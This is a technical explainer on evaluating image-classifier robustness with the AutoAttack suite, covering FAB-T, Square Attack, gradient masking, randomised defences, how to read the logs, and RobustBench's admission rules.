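After the last iteration, the published algorithm searches along the line between the original image and the closest adversarial example. It estimates where the logit difference reaches zero, checks the classifier there, and repeats this three times. AutoAttack's code omits this search. The omission probably matters little for most images, but if the smallest perturbation found for an image is slightly larger than ε, the image counts as robust even if the search would have reduced the perturbation to within ε.

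In AutoAttack, FAB-T runs for 100 iterations per target. Each iteration needs two forward passes through the network and one backward pass, because the attack has to check the class of every new image. An APGD iteration needs only one forward and one backward pass. If FAB-T finds a perturbation within ε, it still completes all 100 iterations for that target and skips the image only for later targets.

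### How close the perturbations come

On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, successful perturbations had an average L-infinity norm of 0.032 with DeepFool and 0.024 with FAB. At ε = 8/255, on 1,000 test images, DeepFool left a robust accuracy of 32.9%, PGD with 100 restarts left 29.6%, and FAB with a single start left 23.8%. PGD used the cross-entropy loss, which may explain some of the gap between it and FAB. At ε = 2/255 the two were nearly equal, with PGD leaving 65.5% and FAB 65.8%.

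Croce and Hein also found that FAB did much worse than PGD on the MNIST network of Mądry's group at ε = 0.325, leaving 81.3% robust accuracy after 100 restarts, compared with 64.7% for PGD. At ε = 0.3, the two results differed by less than a point. Robust accuracy under PGD fell from 87.6% at 0.3 to 13.8% at 0.35, so many images must have an adversarial example at a distance between these two values. When distances cluster like this, an attack that slightly overestimates each one will wrongly count many images as robust at ε. The same overestimate would affect far fewer images on a network whose robust accuracy declines gradually.

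Over 30 L-infinity comparisons on MNIST and CIFAR-10, mean robust accuracy was 45.47% under FAB and 46.07% under PGD, each with 100 restarts. FAB matched or beat every other attack in 17 of the 30 comparisons, and PGD did so in 12. On average, FAB is about as strong as a well-tuned PGD, but on individual models either attack can be stronger by a larger margin.

### Why AutoAttack names the target

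In every iteration, the original, untargeted version of FAB computes the distance to the hyperplane of each wrong class and projects onto the nearest one. This requires the gradient of every logit, which is practical with ten classes but takes too much computation and memory with ImageNet's thousand. The targeted version needs only the gradient of one logit difference per iteration, however many classes there are. AutoAttack runs it against the same nine wrong classes as APGD-T.

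FAB-T, like APGD-T, succeeds if the classifier predicts any wrong class, but fixing a target class makes it search in directions that untargeted FAB would rarely take. On the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group, ten restarts of untargeted FAB reduced robust accuracy to 45.28% at ε = 8/255. Adding five restarts against each of the nine possible target classes reduced it to 44.51%, 0.2 percentage points lower than the best earlier attack had achieved.

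In the AutoAttack paper, Croce and Hein compare targeted and untargeted FAB more widely. Outside MNIST, the comparison covers 32 CIFAR-10 models, because the untargeted version could not run on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. The targeted version gave a lower robust accuracy on 29 models, a higher accuracy on one, and the same accuracy on two. The largest gain was 4.71 points, on a network by Ding and colleagues, but the median was about a third of a point, much less than the 2.5 points that APGD gained from targeting. Targeting probably helps FAB less because the untargeted version already compares all wrong classes in every iteration, so it is less prone to following an unpromising one.

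The targeted version got its better results with less computation. It ran for 900 iterations, against 500 over five restarts for the untargeted version, but each untargeted iteration needs about ten times as many gradients. On MNIST, however, the targeted version was worse on eight of nine models, by 0.50 to 2.31 points. Croce and Hein still kept the targeted version, as they did with APGD-T.

### How far FAB resists gradient masking

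The conference version of *Minimally Distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes FAB as "robust to the phenomenon of gradient obfuscation". The claim holds for saturated losses, where the network's confidence makes the cross-entropy gradient vanish. On a network by Pang and colleagues, PGD with cross-entropy left 90.2% robust accuracy. Two variants of PGD with rescaled logits reduced this to 12.9% and 2.5%, and Croce and Hein reduced it to 0.3% with FAB. The Atzmon network from the previous section kept 79.67% accuracy under APGD-CE and 40.73% under FAB-T.

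In both networks the logits had useful gradients, and only the cross-entropy loss hid them. FAB does not help when the logits themselves have no useful gradient. If the gradient is exactly zero, as it can be with thermometer encoding, the projection does not change any colour value, and the search stays at the original image. On the k-winners-take-all defence, whose gradients are misleading, FAB-T broke no images.

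A misleading gradient may harm FAB-T more than APGD. Under the L-infinity norm, APGD uses only the gradient's sign, but FAB-T also uses its magnitude to set the step length. With a lead of 0.6, a gradient norm of 2,400 gives a distance of 0.00025, about a sixteenth of one level on the 0–255 scale, so the image barely changes. A norm of 0.3 gives a distance of 2, more than the whole pixel range, so the step pushes nearly every colour value towards 0 or 1. If the true slope is closer to 24, the distance should be about 0.025, and neither step is useful.

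FAB-T can search outside the threat model, where it could find useful gradients if training has distorted the network's behaviour only close to the images. Croce and Hein report that FAB is less affected than PGD by the kind of gradient masking against which PGD works best with very large steps. They are more cautious in the AutoAttack paper, where they write that FAB relies on the gradient of the logits but "appears to be effective" on masked models as well. On the network by Zhang and Xu, FAB-T reduced robust accuracy to 38.99%, compared with 69.36% for APGD-CE. But APGD-T reduced it to 37.54%, so a different loss and a fixed target were enough here, without searching for the boundary.

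If robust accuracy is high under APGD-CE but low under FAB-T, a saturated loss is a plausible cause. Agreement between FAB-T and APGD-T is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated attacks, because FAB-T and APGD-T both depend on the gradients of the same logits.

### Why boundary points fail on randomised models

FAB-T looks for the closest adversarial example, which lies on the decision boundary, where the target and the correct class score almost the same. In the example with two colour values, the target led by only 0.002 at the sixth crossing. A deterministic classifier will misclassify that image every time, but a classifier with a random component that shifts the logit difference by 0.1 up or down from run to run will get it right about half the time.

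FAB-T's record-keeping makes this worse. It runs the network once on each new image and keeps only the misclassified image closest to the original. An image on the correct side of the boundary can be misclassified by chance in that single run and replace one that was further away but misclassified on nearly every run. AutoAttack then classifies the recorded image again, and the network will often get an image like this right the second time.

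Croce and Hein say they left FAB out of their tests of randomised defences because boundary points are fragile. They did run it on one family of models whose random component has little influence on the output, and even there FAB was far weaker than APGD. APGD-CE continues past the boundary, so its images are less sensitive to small random shifts in the logits.

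## How Square Attack searches without gradients

APGD-CE, APGD-T and FAB-T all need the network's gradients. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method that needs only the class scores from running the network forwards. Many earlier attacks of this kind used the scores to estimate a gradient, by changing the image very slightly and measuring the effect. If the true gradient is misleading, the estimate is misleading too. Square Attack instead uses random search, making a sizeable random change to the image and keeping it only if it improves the result.

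"Better" here means a smaller margin, the correct class's lead over the strongest wrong class:

$$m(x) = z_y(x) - \max_{k\neq y} z_k(x).$$

This is the Carlini-Wagner loss with its sign reversed, so the attack minimises it. A negative margin means the classifier is wrong. Multiplying all logits by a positive constant scales the margin but doesn't change which of two images has the smaller one, so it affects the search only through rounding.

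### One square at a time

Under the L-infinity norm, the attack takes these steps:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, shift each colour channel by +ε or −ε at random.
2. Take the current side length from a fixed schedule and place a square of that size at a random position inside the image.
3. Draw a random sign for each colour channel, and set that channel to +ε or −ε relative to the original image throughout the square.
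4. Run the network on the result. Keep the change if the margin is lower than the lowest one so far, and otherwise undo it.
5. Go back to step 2 until the network misclassifies the image or the budget runs out.

Each pass through the network is one query, and AutoAttack allows 5,000 per image.

With ε = 8, the stripes change a colour value of 100, on the scale from 0 to 255, to either 92 or 108. If a later square covers it and the randomly chosen sign is plus, the value becomes 108, whichever it was before. Every changed value is therefore exactly 8 above or below the original, unless that would take it below 0 or above 255, in which case it is set to that limit.

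The code in Torchattacks, which follows AutoAttack's own, draws a single square per iteration and tries it on every unbroken image in the batch, so changing the batch size can change the result slightly even with the same random seed. The code also rounds positions down, so no square reaches the bottom row or the rightmost column, and the initial stripes remain there. The random draws have a modest effect. When Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked 1,000 images with ten different seeds on one adversarially trained network, the standard deviation of robust accuracy was 0.1 points under L-infinity and 1.4 points under L2.

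The L2 version distributes a fixed total perturbation length across the image. It starts from a five-by-five grid of patterns instead of stripes. Each pattern has a positive and a negative peak side by side, both fading outwards. At each step, the attack picks two windows at random, erases the perturbation in one, and uses the freed length to add another such pattern in the other.

### How the squares shrink

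The schedule sets p, the share of the image's pixels that a square covers. On an image w pixels wide, the square's side is the whole number closest to √(p·w²). For a budget of 10,000 queries, Andriushchenko and colleagues halve p after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 queries. The Torchattacks code also halves p after 500 queries, so its squares are smaller from then on.

AutoAttack starts at p = 0.8. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels, so the first squares have a side of √819.2 ≈ 28.6, which rounds to 29. The later sides are:

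| Queries | p in the published schedule | Side in pixels, published schedule | Side in pixels, code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0.8 | 29 | 29 |
| 11–50 | 0.4 | 20 | 20 |
| 51–200 | 0.2 | 14 | 14 |
| 201–500 | 0.1 | 10 | 10 |
| 501–1,000 | 0.1 | 10 | 7 |
| 1,001–2,000 | 0.05 | 7 | 5 |
| 2,001–4,000 | 0.025 | 5 | 4 |
| 4,001–6,000 | 0.0125 | 4 | 3 |
| 6,001–8,000 | 0.00625 | 3 | 2 |
| 8,001–10,000 | 0.003125 | 2 | 1 |

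AutoAttack never reaches the last two rows. It uses the halving points meant for 10,000 queries but stops at 5,000, as *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks* (Yatsura, Metzen and Hein, 2021) points out. The search ends halfway through the stage with squares four pixels wide (three in the code), so it never makes the finest adjustments. On a 224 × 224 ImageNet photograph, the smallest squares it tries are 25 pixels wide by the published schedule and 18 by the code.

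Small squares matter late in the search, because by then a large one is likely to overwrite changes that were helping. Yatsura and colleagues compared AutoAttack's schedule with the original one, which fits all its halvings into the user's query budget. With 5,000 queries on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the original schedule gave lower robust accuracy on all 16 L-infinity models, by 0.1 to 2.8 points. The two schedules also start from different values of p, so stopping the halvings early may not account for the whole difference. On five L2 models, AutoAttack's schedule did better by about one point.

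Yatsura and colleagues also trained a small network to choose the size and colour of each square, partly from how often recent changes had succeeded. On the 16 L-infinity models, this reduced robust accuracy by 0.9 to 3.8 points compared with AutoAttack's schedule. The robust accuracy that Square Attack reports therefore depends on choices made by hand, even though the user has nothing to tune.

Torchattacks rescales the square-size schedule by default. With 5,000 queries, it uses the last 1,000 to test single-pixel changes to a CIFAR-10 image, so its results are not directly comparable with AutoAttack's.

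### Why squares, and why the full ε

The first layer of a convolutional network slides small filters across the image and, at each position, computes a weighted sum of the pixels under the filter. A perturbation can change this sum by the largest possible amount only if it covers the whole patch under the filter. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that, for a given number of changed pixels, a square (or the shape closest to one) contains the most complete patches. With 36 pixels and a 3 × 3 filter, a 6 × 6 square contains 16 patches, a 4 × 9 rectangle 14, and a 3 × 12 rectangle 10, while scattered pixels usually contain none.

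This argument gives an intuition about the first layer but doesn't prove that squares are the best choice. To change a filter's output the most, a perturbation must also match the signs of the filter's weights, and a square of uniform colour can't do this when the weights have mixed signs within a channel. If the weights sum to zero in each channel, as in a simple edge detector, the square changes the filter's output only along the square's border.

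Square Attack uses one sign per colour channel within each square because neighbouring pixels often have similar gradients. If the gradient is constant across a 10 × 10 square, 100 changes with the same sign add up to 100 units of effect. With independent random signs, most of the changes cancel, leaving about 10 units. The attack never computes this gradient, but its random changes are more likely to have a noticeable effect if they resemble it.

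To test these choices separately, Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked an ordinary ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on 1,000 ImageNet images with ε = 0.05. Every variant eventually broke every image that the network had classified correctly, but the average number of queries differed:

| Shape of the change | Signs | Starting point | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | One per channel | Vertical stripes | 73 |
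| Square | One per channel | Independent random values | 91 |
| Rectangle | One per channel | Vertical stripes | 93 |
| Square | Independent for every value | Vertical stripes | 153 |
| Scattered pixels | One per channel | Vertical stripes | 339 |
| Scattered pixels | Independent for every value | Vertical stripes | 401 |

Keeping the changed pixels together made the largest difference, and the exact shape mattered much less. The attack also worked on three networks with dilated convolutions, whose filters skip pixels, and its average query count ranged from 48 to 86 across them.

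Shifting every value by the full ε helps because successful L-infinity perturbations usually shift almost every value that far. If the margin were a linear function of the image, the best perturbation would move every value as far as allowed in the direction that helps the attack. Using only full shifts gives the search just two options for each colour value. It also makes each trial's change as large as possible, so its effect on the margin is easier to measure. But Square Attack cannot find an adversarial example that requires shifts smaller than ε.

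### Query counts on undefended networks

Square Attack first attracted attention because it needed few queries. This matters to attackers who can reach a classifier only through a paid or rate-limited service, and earlier methods often needed several hundred queries per image. Andriushchenko and colleagues compared the attacks on three ordinary ImageNet networks, with ε = 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries. Square Attack needed an average of 197 queries for Inception v3, 73 for ResNet-50 and 31 for VGG-16. It failed on 0.3% of the images for Inception v3 and on almost none for the other two.

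The closest competitor, an attack by Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, averaged 471, 129 and 95 queries. Andriushchenko and colleagues summarise this in the published version of their paper as a 1.8- to 3-fold improvement. Square Attack's median on VGG-16 was one query, so the random stripes alone were enough for at least half of the images it broke.

The L2 version was less dominant. It failed on 7.1% of the images for Inception v3, though its rivals failed on more.

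These experiments used undefended networks and, for L-infinity, a starting p of 0.05. Adversarially trained networks are much harder to attack, so the low query counts don't suggest that 5,000 is plenty for them.

### What success and failure show

When Square Attack breaks an image, it has found an adversarial example, whether the gradients are accurate, misleading or zero. If the three gradient-based attacks failed on the same image, they missed an adversarial example.

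*Less is more?* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) adds the four attacks one at a time on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. On a network with obfuscated gradients, the first three attacks left 244 images correctly classified, and Square Attack broke 109 of these. On an adversarially trained WideResNet, Square Attack broke no further images but nearly doubled the running time, from 1,258 to 2,449 seconds. Most of this extra time is unavoidable on a robust model, because the attack uses its full budget on every image it fails to break.

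Andriushchenko and colleagues tested attacks at ε = 16/255 on a CIFAR-10 network trained with a penalty on large logits. A single run of PGD left 27.0% robust accuracy, and Bandits, an attack that estimates gradients from scores, left 27.7%. Square Attack reduced this to 7.2% in one run. PGD with 100 restarts lowered it further, to 1.7%, so Square Attack still missed many adversarial examples.

A failure of Square Attack is weak evidence of robustness. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so 5,000 queries is fewer than two per value. A square three pixels wide can have 900 positions and eight colours, which makes 7,200 possible changes, and AutoAttack tries at most 1,000 squares of that size. Each change also has to lower the margin by itself, so if two squares would help only in combination, the search rejects whichever it tries first.

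On the Mądry network from the first section, Square Attack failed on 906 images that at least one of the other three attacks broke. The search is often still making progress when it stops. On the 16 L-infinity models that Yatsura and colleagues tested with AutoAttack's schedule, the second 2,500 queries reduced robust accuracy by another 1.9 to 4.5 points.

Andriushchenko and colleagues prove convergence only for a variant of Square Attack that draws a separate sign for every colour value. The proof assumes a smooth loss and no limit on the perturbation. It guarantees only that the search approaches a point where the gradient is close to zero, which need not be an adversarial example.

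### When the scores give no guidance

Square Attack needs scores that change as the image gets closer to the decision boundary. It keeps a change to the image only if the measured margin falls or the classifier makes a mistake, so it can't move across a region where the margin stays the same.

The same rounding that makes the cross-entropy gradient vanish can also make scores flat. Suppose a model returns probabilities instead of logits, and the underlying logits are 120, 100, 40 and 20, as in the earlier example. The probability of the correct class rounds to 1, and the runner-up's is so small that the computed margin is exactly 1. If a square narrows the gap between the leading logits from 20 to 18, the computed margin is still 1, so the attack discards a useful change. It would have kept the change if it had access to the logits.

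Coarsely rounded scores cause a similar problem. If a defence rounds its scores to one decimal place, 2.12 and 1.48 appear as 2.1 and 1.5. A square that changes them to 2.09 and 1.51 reduces the true margin from 0.64 to 0.58, but the reported margin is still 0.6. Many such improvements could add up to a misclassification, but the search discards each one. In the extreme case, where a model returns only the predicted class, the attack succeeds only if the starting stripes, or a single square added to them, happens to cause an error.

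Random outputs mislead the search because it compares each new margin with the lowest one measured so far. Suppose uniform noise shifts every measurement by up to 0.1 in either direction. An image with a true margin of 0.50 measures 0.41, and the attack stores that number. A better image with a true margin of 0.45 now has only a 30% chance of measuring below 0.41. The longer the search runs, the more likely it is that a misleadingly low measurement blocks real progress.

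A chance misclassification can also end the search too early. The Torchattacks code stops searching on an image at the first misclassification, then runs the network on it once more. If the network classifies it correctly this time, the image counts as robust, no matter how much of the query budget remains.

But randomness does not always protect a model from Square Attack. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked a defence that averages the network's outputs over random points around the image. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, robust accuracy was 88.4% under PGD and 15.8% under Square Attack. On ImageNet, the figures were 76.1% and 0.4%. The averaging probably removed enough noise for the search to distinguish better images from worse ones.

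## Running the suite to get a separate figure for each attack

AutoAttack runs its four attacks in sequence, and by default each one runs only on the images that the earlier attacks failed to break. The figure logged after an attack therefore depends on the attacks that ran before it. To get a separate figure for each attack, the evaluator has to call a different function, which takes longer because it runs every attack on the full set of images.

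### The default run

The suite needs a function that takes images with colour values from 0 to 1 and returns logits. If the network takes rescaled colour values, this function has to do the rescaling, because the suite measures ε and clips images on the 0–1 scale.

The suite first classifies the unaltered images. Those that the network gets wrong count as broken from the start, and no attack receives them. For APGD-CE, APGD-T, FAB-T and Square Attack, in that order, it then repeats these steps:

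1. Collect the original versions of all images that are still unbroken.
2. Run the attack on them, batch by batch.
3. Classify the images that the attack returns, and mark an image as broken if the network gets the altered version wrong.
4. Log the share of all test images that remain unbroken.

The log line from step 4, which begins with "robust accuracy after" and the name of the attack, gives the cumulative accuracy. The drop from one such line to the next counts only the images that the second attack broke and no earlier attack had broken. APGD-CE runs first, so it is the only attack whose cumulative accuracy is also its individual accuracy. If an attack breaks the last remaining image, the run stops and the log has no lines for the later attacks.

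Individual mode runs the same procedure once per attack, each time starting with every image that the network classifies correctly without alteration. Its log lines begin with "robust accuracy by", so a reader can tell from the word "by" that a figure is for one attack alone.

### Ten invented test points

Suppose a network classifies nine of ten test points correctly, and the attacks, each run alone, have these results:

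| Point | Unaltered | APGD-CE | APGD-T | FAB-T | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | right | broken | broken | broken | broken |
| 3 | right | broken | broken | broken | survives |
| 4 | right | broken | broken | survives | survives |
| 5 | right | broken | survives | broken | survives |
| 6 | right | survives | broken | broken | survives |
| 7 | right | survives | broken | broken | survives |
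| 8 | right | survives | survives | survives | broken |
| 9 | right | survives | survives | survives | survives |
| 10 | right | survives | survives | survives | survives |

The two modes turn this one set of results into different figures:

| Attack | Individual accuracy | Cumulative accuracy | Newly broken points |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 50% | 50% | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| APGD-T | 40% | 30% | 6, 7 |
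| FAB-T | 40% | 30% | none |
| Square Attack | 70% | 20% | 8 |

Run alone, FAB-T breaks five points, as many as APGD-T and more than APGD-CE. It does not change the cumulative column because APGD-CE or APGD-T has already broken each of those points. If FAB-T ran before APGD-T, it would break points 6 and 7 first, and APGD-T would appear to add nothing.

By contrast, Square Attack is by far the weakest attack alone, but it breaks point 8, which no gradient-based attack can. The individual figures don't show this. The combined accuracy of 20% is also lower than all four individual figures, so the evaluator cannot get it by taking the smallest.

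The individual figures also don't show how much the attacks overlap. APGD-T and FAB-T each break five of the nine points, so they must share at least one and could share all five. Only the point-by-point results show that they share four in this example (points 2, 3, 6 and 7).

### A published log, line by line

One public log contains the output of a default run on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at ε = 8/255. Its first lines show the version (standard) and the four attacks, followed by the initial accuracy. This was 93.27%, so APGD-CE received the 9,327 correctly classified images.

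The next lines report on one batch each. The first gives batch 1 of 37 for APGD-CE, with 53 out of 256 images "successfully perturbed". The other batches also hold 256 images, except the last, which holds 111. Adding up the batches for each attack gives:

| Attack | Images received | Images broken | Robust accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 9,327 | 1,937 | 73.90% |
| APGD-T | 7,390 | 282 | 71.08% |
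| FAB-T | 7,108 | 1 | 71.07% |
| Square Attack | 7,107 | 0 | 71.07% |

FAB-T broke a single image, in its eleventh batch. We can't tell from this log how strong FAB-T is on this network, because it never received the 2,219 images that the two APGD attacks had already broken. It failed on the 7,107 images that survived the whole run, so the network's accuracy against FAB-T alone is at least 71.07%. If FAB-T had also failed on all 2,219 of the others, that accuracy would be 93.26%. The same reasoning puts the accuracy against APGD-T alone between 71.08% and 90.45%. Different random draws between runs could shift these limits slightly.

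The time on each line is cumulative too, so the 84,616 seconds after Square Attack are the total for all four attacks.

The log ends with a check of the altered images. The largest change to any colour value is 0.03137, which is 8/255 rounded. No value is undefined, and all values lie between 0 and 1. If the largest change exceeded ε, some of the successful attacks would be outside the threat model.

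### Saving results for every point

Both modes take only a few lines of Python:

```python
from autoattack import AutoAttack

def new_suite():
    return AutoAttack(model, norm='Linf', eps=8/255,
                      version='standard', seed=0)

merged = new_suite().run_standard_evaluation(x, y, bs=250)
separate = new_suite().run_standard_evaluation_individual(x, y, bs=250)
```

The first call returns one altered version of each image, from whichever attack succeeded on it, or the original if none did. The second returns a complete set for each attack, so `separate['fab-t']` holds the images from FAB-T. Classifying each set and comparing the predictions with the labels gives a table like the one for the ten invented points, which the evaluator can use to calculate the individual accuracies, the combined accuracy, every overlap, and the cumulative figures for any order of attacks. Saving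 the images lets anyone check the successes without repeating the attacks.

The example creates a new suite for each call because a run in individual mode changes the object's settings. Afterwards, its progress log is off and its list of attacks contains only Square Attack, so a default run on the same object would run only that attack, without the usual log lines.

A default run can also write its progress to a file and resume after an interruption. The file records which images remain unbroken and which attacks have finished, but not which attack broke which image. After a restart, the suite returns only the adversarial examples from the new session.

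Without a fixed seed, the suite takes new seeds from the clock as it runs. Croce and Hein explain in the software's documentation that all attacks use the same seed when one is fixed. Even then, the two evaluation modes can disagree on a few images, because the later attacks receive different batches in each mode and the random draws fall on different images. Anyone who wants to repeat a run should therefore record the seed, the batch size and the order of the images.

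The number of test points limits how precisely the suite can measure each attack. With a robust accuracy near 50%, the sampling standard error is 0.5 percentage points for 10,000 points and 1.6 for 1,000. Differences between attacks on the same points are more precise, but they often involve only a few images. On the Mądry network from the first section, APGD-T missed 24 images that another attack broke. A random sample of 1,000 test images would contain two or three of these on average, and about 8% of such samples would contain none.

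### Standard, plus, rand and custom

The `version` setting determines which attacks run, and in which order:

| Version | Attacks |
|---|---|
| standard | APGD-CE (one run), APGD-T (nine targets), FAB-T (nine targets), Square Attack (5,000 queries) |
| plus | APGD-CE, untargeted APGD on the DLR loss and untargeted FAB (five runs each), Square Attack, APGD-T, FAB-T |
| rand | APGD-CE and untargeted APGD on the DLR loss (one run each, with 20 gradients averaged per step) |
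| custom | whichever attacks the user lists |

These settings apply to the L-infinity and L2 norms. Under the L1 norm, the standard version runs APGD-CE five times and uses only five targets for APGD-T.

The standard version of AutoAttack changed in August 2020. Croce and Hein's original suite ran three untargeted gradient-based attacks with five restarts each. They replaced two of these, APGD on the DLR loss and FAB, with targeted versions to make the suite faster, more accurate and usable with many classes. AutoAttack breakdowns from before that month therefore cover different attacks. In logs, `apgd-dlr` and `fab` are the untargeted attacks, and `apgd-t` and `fab-t` are the targeted ones.

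The plus version runs Square Attack fourth, before APGD-T and FAB-T, so its cumulative figures aren't directly comparable with those of a standard run. The drop at Square Attack includes images that APGD-T would have broken first in a standard run, so a large drop there is weaker evidence that the gradients are unreliable.

A custom run of APGD-CE uses five restarts by default, while the standard and rand versions use one. Unless the user changes this setting, the custom run is stronger than the APGD-CE in a standard breakdown. To run the standard APGD-CE alone, it is easier to select the standard version and then shorten its list of attacks. Leaving attacks out saves time but makes the breakdown less informative.

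### Averaging gradients on random models

The rand version is for classifiers with a random component. It uses Expectation over Transformation (EoT), which Athalye and colleagues had used against such defences. At each step, APGD computes the gradient 20 times at the same image, with fresh randomness each time, and uses the average.

Suppose the true gradient for one colour value is 0.1, and the network's randomness adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. A single gradient then has the correct sign 63% of the time. Averaging 20 independent gradients reduces the noise to 0.3/√20 ≈ 0.067, and the sign is correct 93% of the time. Under the L-infinity norm, APGD uses only the sign, so averaging improves the step a great deal. Each attack then needs about 2,000 gradients per image instead of 100.

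A rand breakdown has only two figures, both from gradient-based attacks. It leaves out Square Attack, so the evaluator can't compare them with a search that ignores gradients. Adding Square Attack by hand may not help much, since *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) warns that black-box attacks can be weak against randomised ensembles. The suite also runs the network only once to decide whether an altered image counts as broken. In *AutoAttackFix*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used 20 runs instead and report a success rate up to 10 percentage points higher on defences that clean images with a diffusion model.

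### The automatic warnings

In September 2021 Croce and Hein added checks for models on which AutoAttack's standard version may be unsuitable or insufficient. The checks print a warning but don't stop the evaluation, so a run can end with a normal-looking figure and a warning thousands of lines earlier in the output. Three of the checks run before any attack starts and examine only the first batch.

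If the scores for every image lie between 0 and 1 and add up to one, AutoAttack displays a warning that the model may be returning probabilities instead of logits. In that case, rounding in the softmax of a confident network may have erased differences between scores that the DLR loss and FAB-T need.

The suite checks for random outputs by running the same batch through the network several times. If the results differ, it warns the evaluator and recommends the rand version. An evaluator can also trigger this warning by accident, for instance by leaving on dropout, which disables random neurons during training. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* calls the warning easy to miss.

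Some defences run an optimisation at inference, adjusting the image or the network's weights each time they make a prediction. The suite looks for them by checking whether an ordinary prediction calls PyTorch's gradient functions, which a plain classifier doesn't need. This check would miss a defence that optimises without gradients.

**The zero-gradient check** is part of APGD and counts the images whose gradient is exactly zero at the start of a search. It applies only to the DLR loss, so a network on which only the cross-entropy gradient vanishes can pass without a warning. A network whose gradients are nonzero but misleading can also pass.

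**Square Attack lowers the accuracy.** The last check runs after the attacks. Croce and colleagues set it to give a warning when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points from the level the gradient-based attacks reached. This takes at least 21 images that only Square Attack broke in a set of 10,000, but just one in a set of fewer than 500.

The idea for this check came from the k-winners-take-all network by Xiao and colleagues. Square Attack lowered the network's cumulative accuracy by more than ten points, and the full AutoAttack suite left robust accuracy at 18.50%. When Croce and colleagues gave Square Attack 30 restarts instead of one, robust accuracy fell to 7.40%, so Square Attack's large drop in the first run was a correct sign that 18.50% was too high.

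Individual mode cannot make this comparison because it evaluates one attack at a time. When Square Attack finishes, the suite has only the accuracy under that attack and the accuracy on unaltered images. The same happens if a default run stops after FAB-T and resumes with only Square Attack left. The absence of a warning is therefore uninformative in both cases. After an individual run, the evaluator can count the images that Square Attack broke and the other three did not, and divide by the number of test images. For the ten invented points, this gives one in ten, far above the threshold.

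A further check compares the number of classes with the number of targets, because nine targets require at least ten classes.

### Which models RobustBench accepts

The RobustBench leaderboard uses the same standard evaluation for every entry, so Croce and colleagues set three conditions to admit only models for which they consider that evaluation trustworthy.

The model must generally have nonzero gradients with respect to the image. Defences that round their inputs to a few levels fail this condition. Attacking them requires either a gradient-free method, which tends to be weaker, or a smooth substitute for the rounding step, designed separately for each defence. Croce and colleagues know of no defence based only on zero gradients that achieves competitive robustness.

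The prediction must also be deterministic. EoT often works on random models, but not always, and randomness also makes gradient-free searches less reliable. Accuracy also becomes ambiguous if a network classifies the same image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, because it then depends on how many runs the evaluator counts and how they combine them.

Finally, the model must not run an optimisation loop while making a prediction. Differentiating through such a loop is difficult or takes an enormous amount of computation, and successful attacks usually need a loss written for that particular defence.

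The conditions exclude some defences that may be robust. Croce and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias and say they will relax the rules if someone develops a reliable standard test for the excluded types. Meeting the conditions also doesn't guarantee an accurate figure. RobustBench accepted the Xiao network, for example, but marked its entry as potentially unreliable. The leaderboard therefore has a separate column for the lowest robust accuracy found by AutoAttack or any other evaluation, and Croce and colleagues invite outside researchers to submit stronger attacks.

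## The usual breakdown of an adversarially trained model

Most adversarially trained networks give a similar breakdown. Robust accuracy is lowest under APGD-T, slightly higher under FAB-T, a few points higher under APGD-CE, and highest by a wide margin under Square Attack. An evaluator needs to know the normal size of these gaps to recognise an odd result.

Croce and Hein ran each attack alone on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at ε = 8/255. Their list includes the Mądry network from the first section and adversarially trained networks by Engstrom, Rice and Carmon and their colleagues (in percent):

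| Network | Unaltered | APGD-CE | APGD-T | FAB-T | Square Attack | All four combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Engstrom | 87.03 | 51.72 | 49.32 | 49.81 | 58.12 | 49.25 |
| Rice | 85.34 | 57.00 | 53.43 | 53.83 | 61.37 | 53.42 |
| Carmon | 89.69 | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 |

The full list has 28 CIFAR-10 networks with ε at or near 8/255, and 16 of them have this pattern. On these, APGD-CE leaves accuracy 0.5 to 3.9 points higher than APGD-T does, and Square Attack leaves it 6.3 to 10.3 points higher. FAB-T is within 0.6 points of APGD-T on 15 of them and leaves accuracy 1.8 points higher on the other.

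For all 16 networks with the usual breakdown, the designers' published accuracy was within 5 points of AutoAttack's combined figure. For ten of the other twelve, it was more than 10 points too high. These two facts are not independent, because many designers had used PGD with cross-entropy, which usually gives a result close to APGD-CE's. Still, PGD is unlikely to have badly misled a designer whose network has the usual breakdown.

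### Why the attacks rank in this order

APGD-T differs from APGD-CE in three ways: it uses another loss, it names its targets, and it runs up to nine times instead of once. Croce and Hein also report results for five runs of APGD with each untargeted loss, which help to separate the three:

| Network | APGD-CE, one run | APGD-CE, five runs | Untargeted DLR, five runs | APGD-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
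| Mądry | 44.75 | 44.56 | 46.03 | 44.28 |
| Engstrom | 51.72 | 51.52 | 52.65 | 49.32 |
| Rice | 57.00 | 56.76 | 55.72 | 53.43 |
| Carmon | 61.74 | 61.47 | 60.64 | 59.54 |

Four more runs of APGD-CE lower robust accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.3 points. Switching to the DLR loss strengthens the attack on the Rice and Carmon networks but weakens it on the other two. Targeting specific classes lowers accuracy on all four networks, by 1.1 to 3.3 points, and probably accounts for most of APGD-T's lead. The lead is small on the Mądry network because DLR is less effective than cross-entropy there, which cancels most of the gain from targeting.

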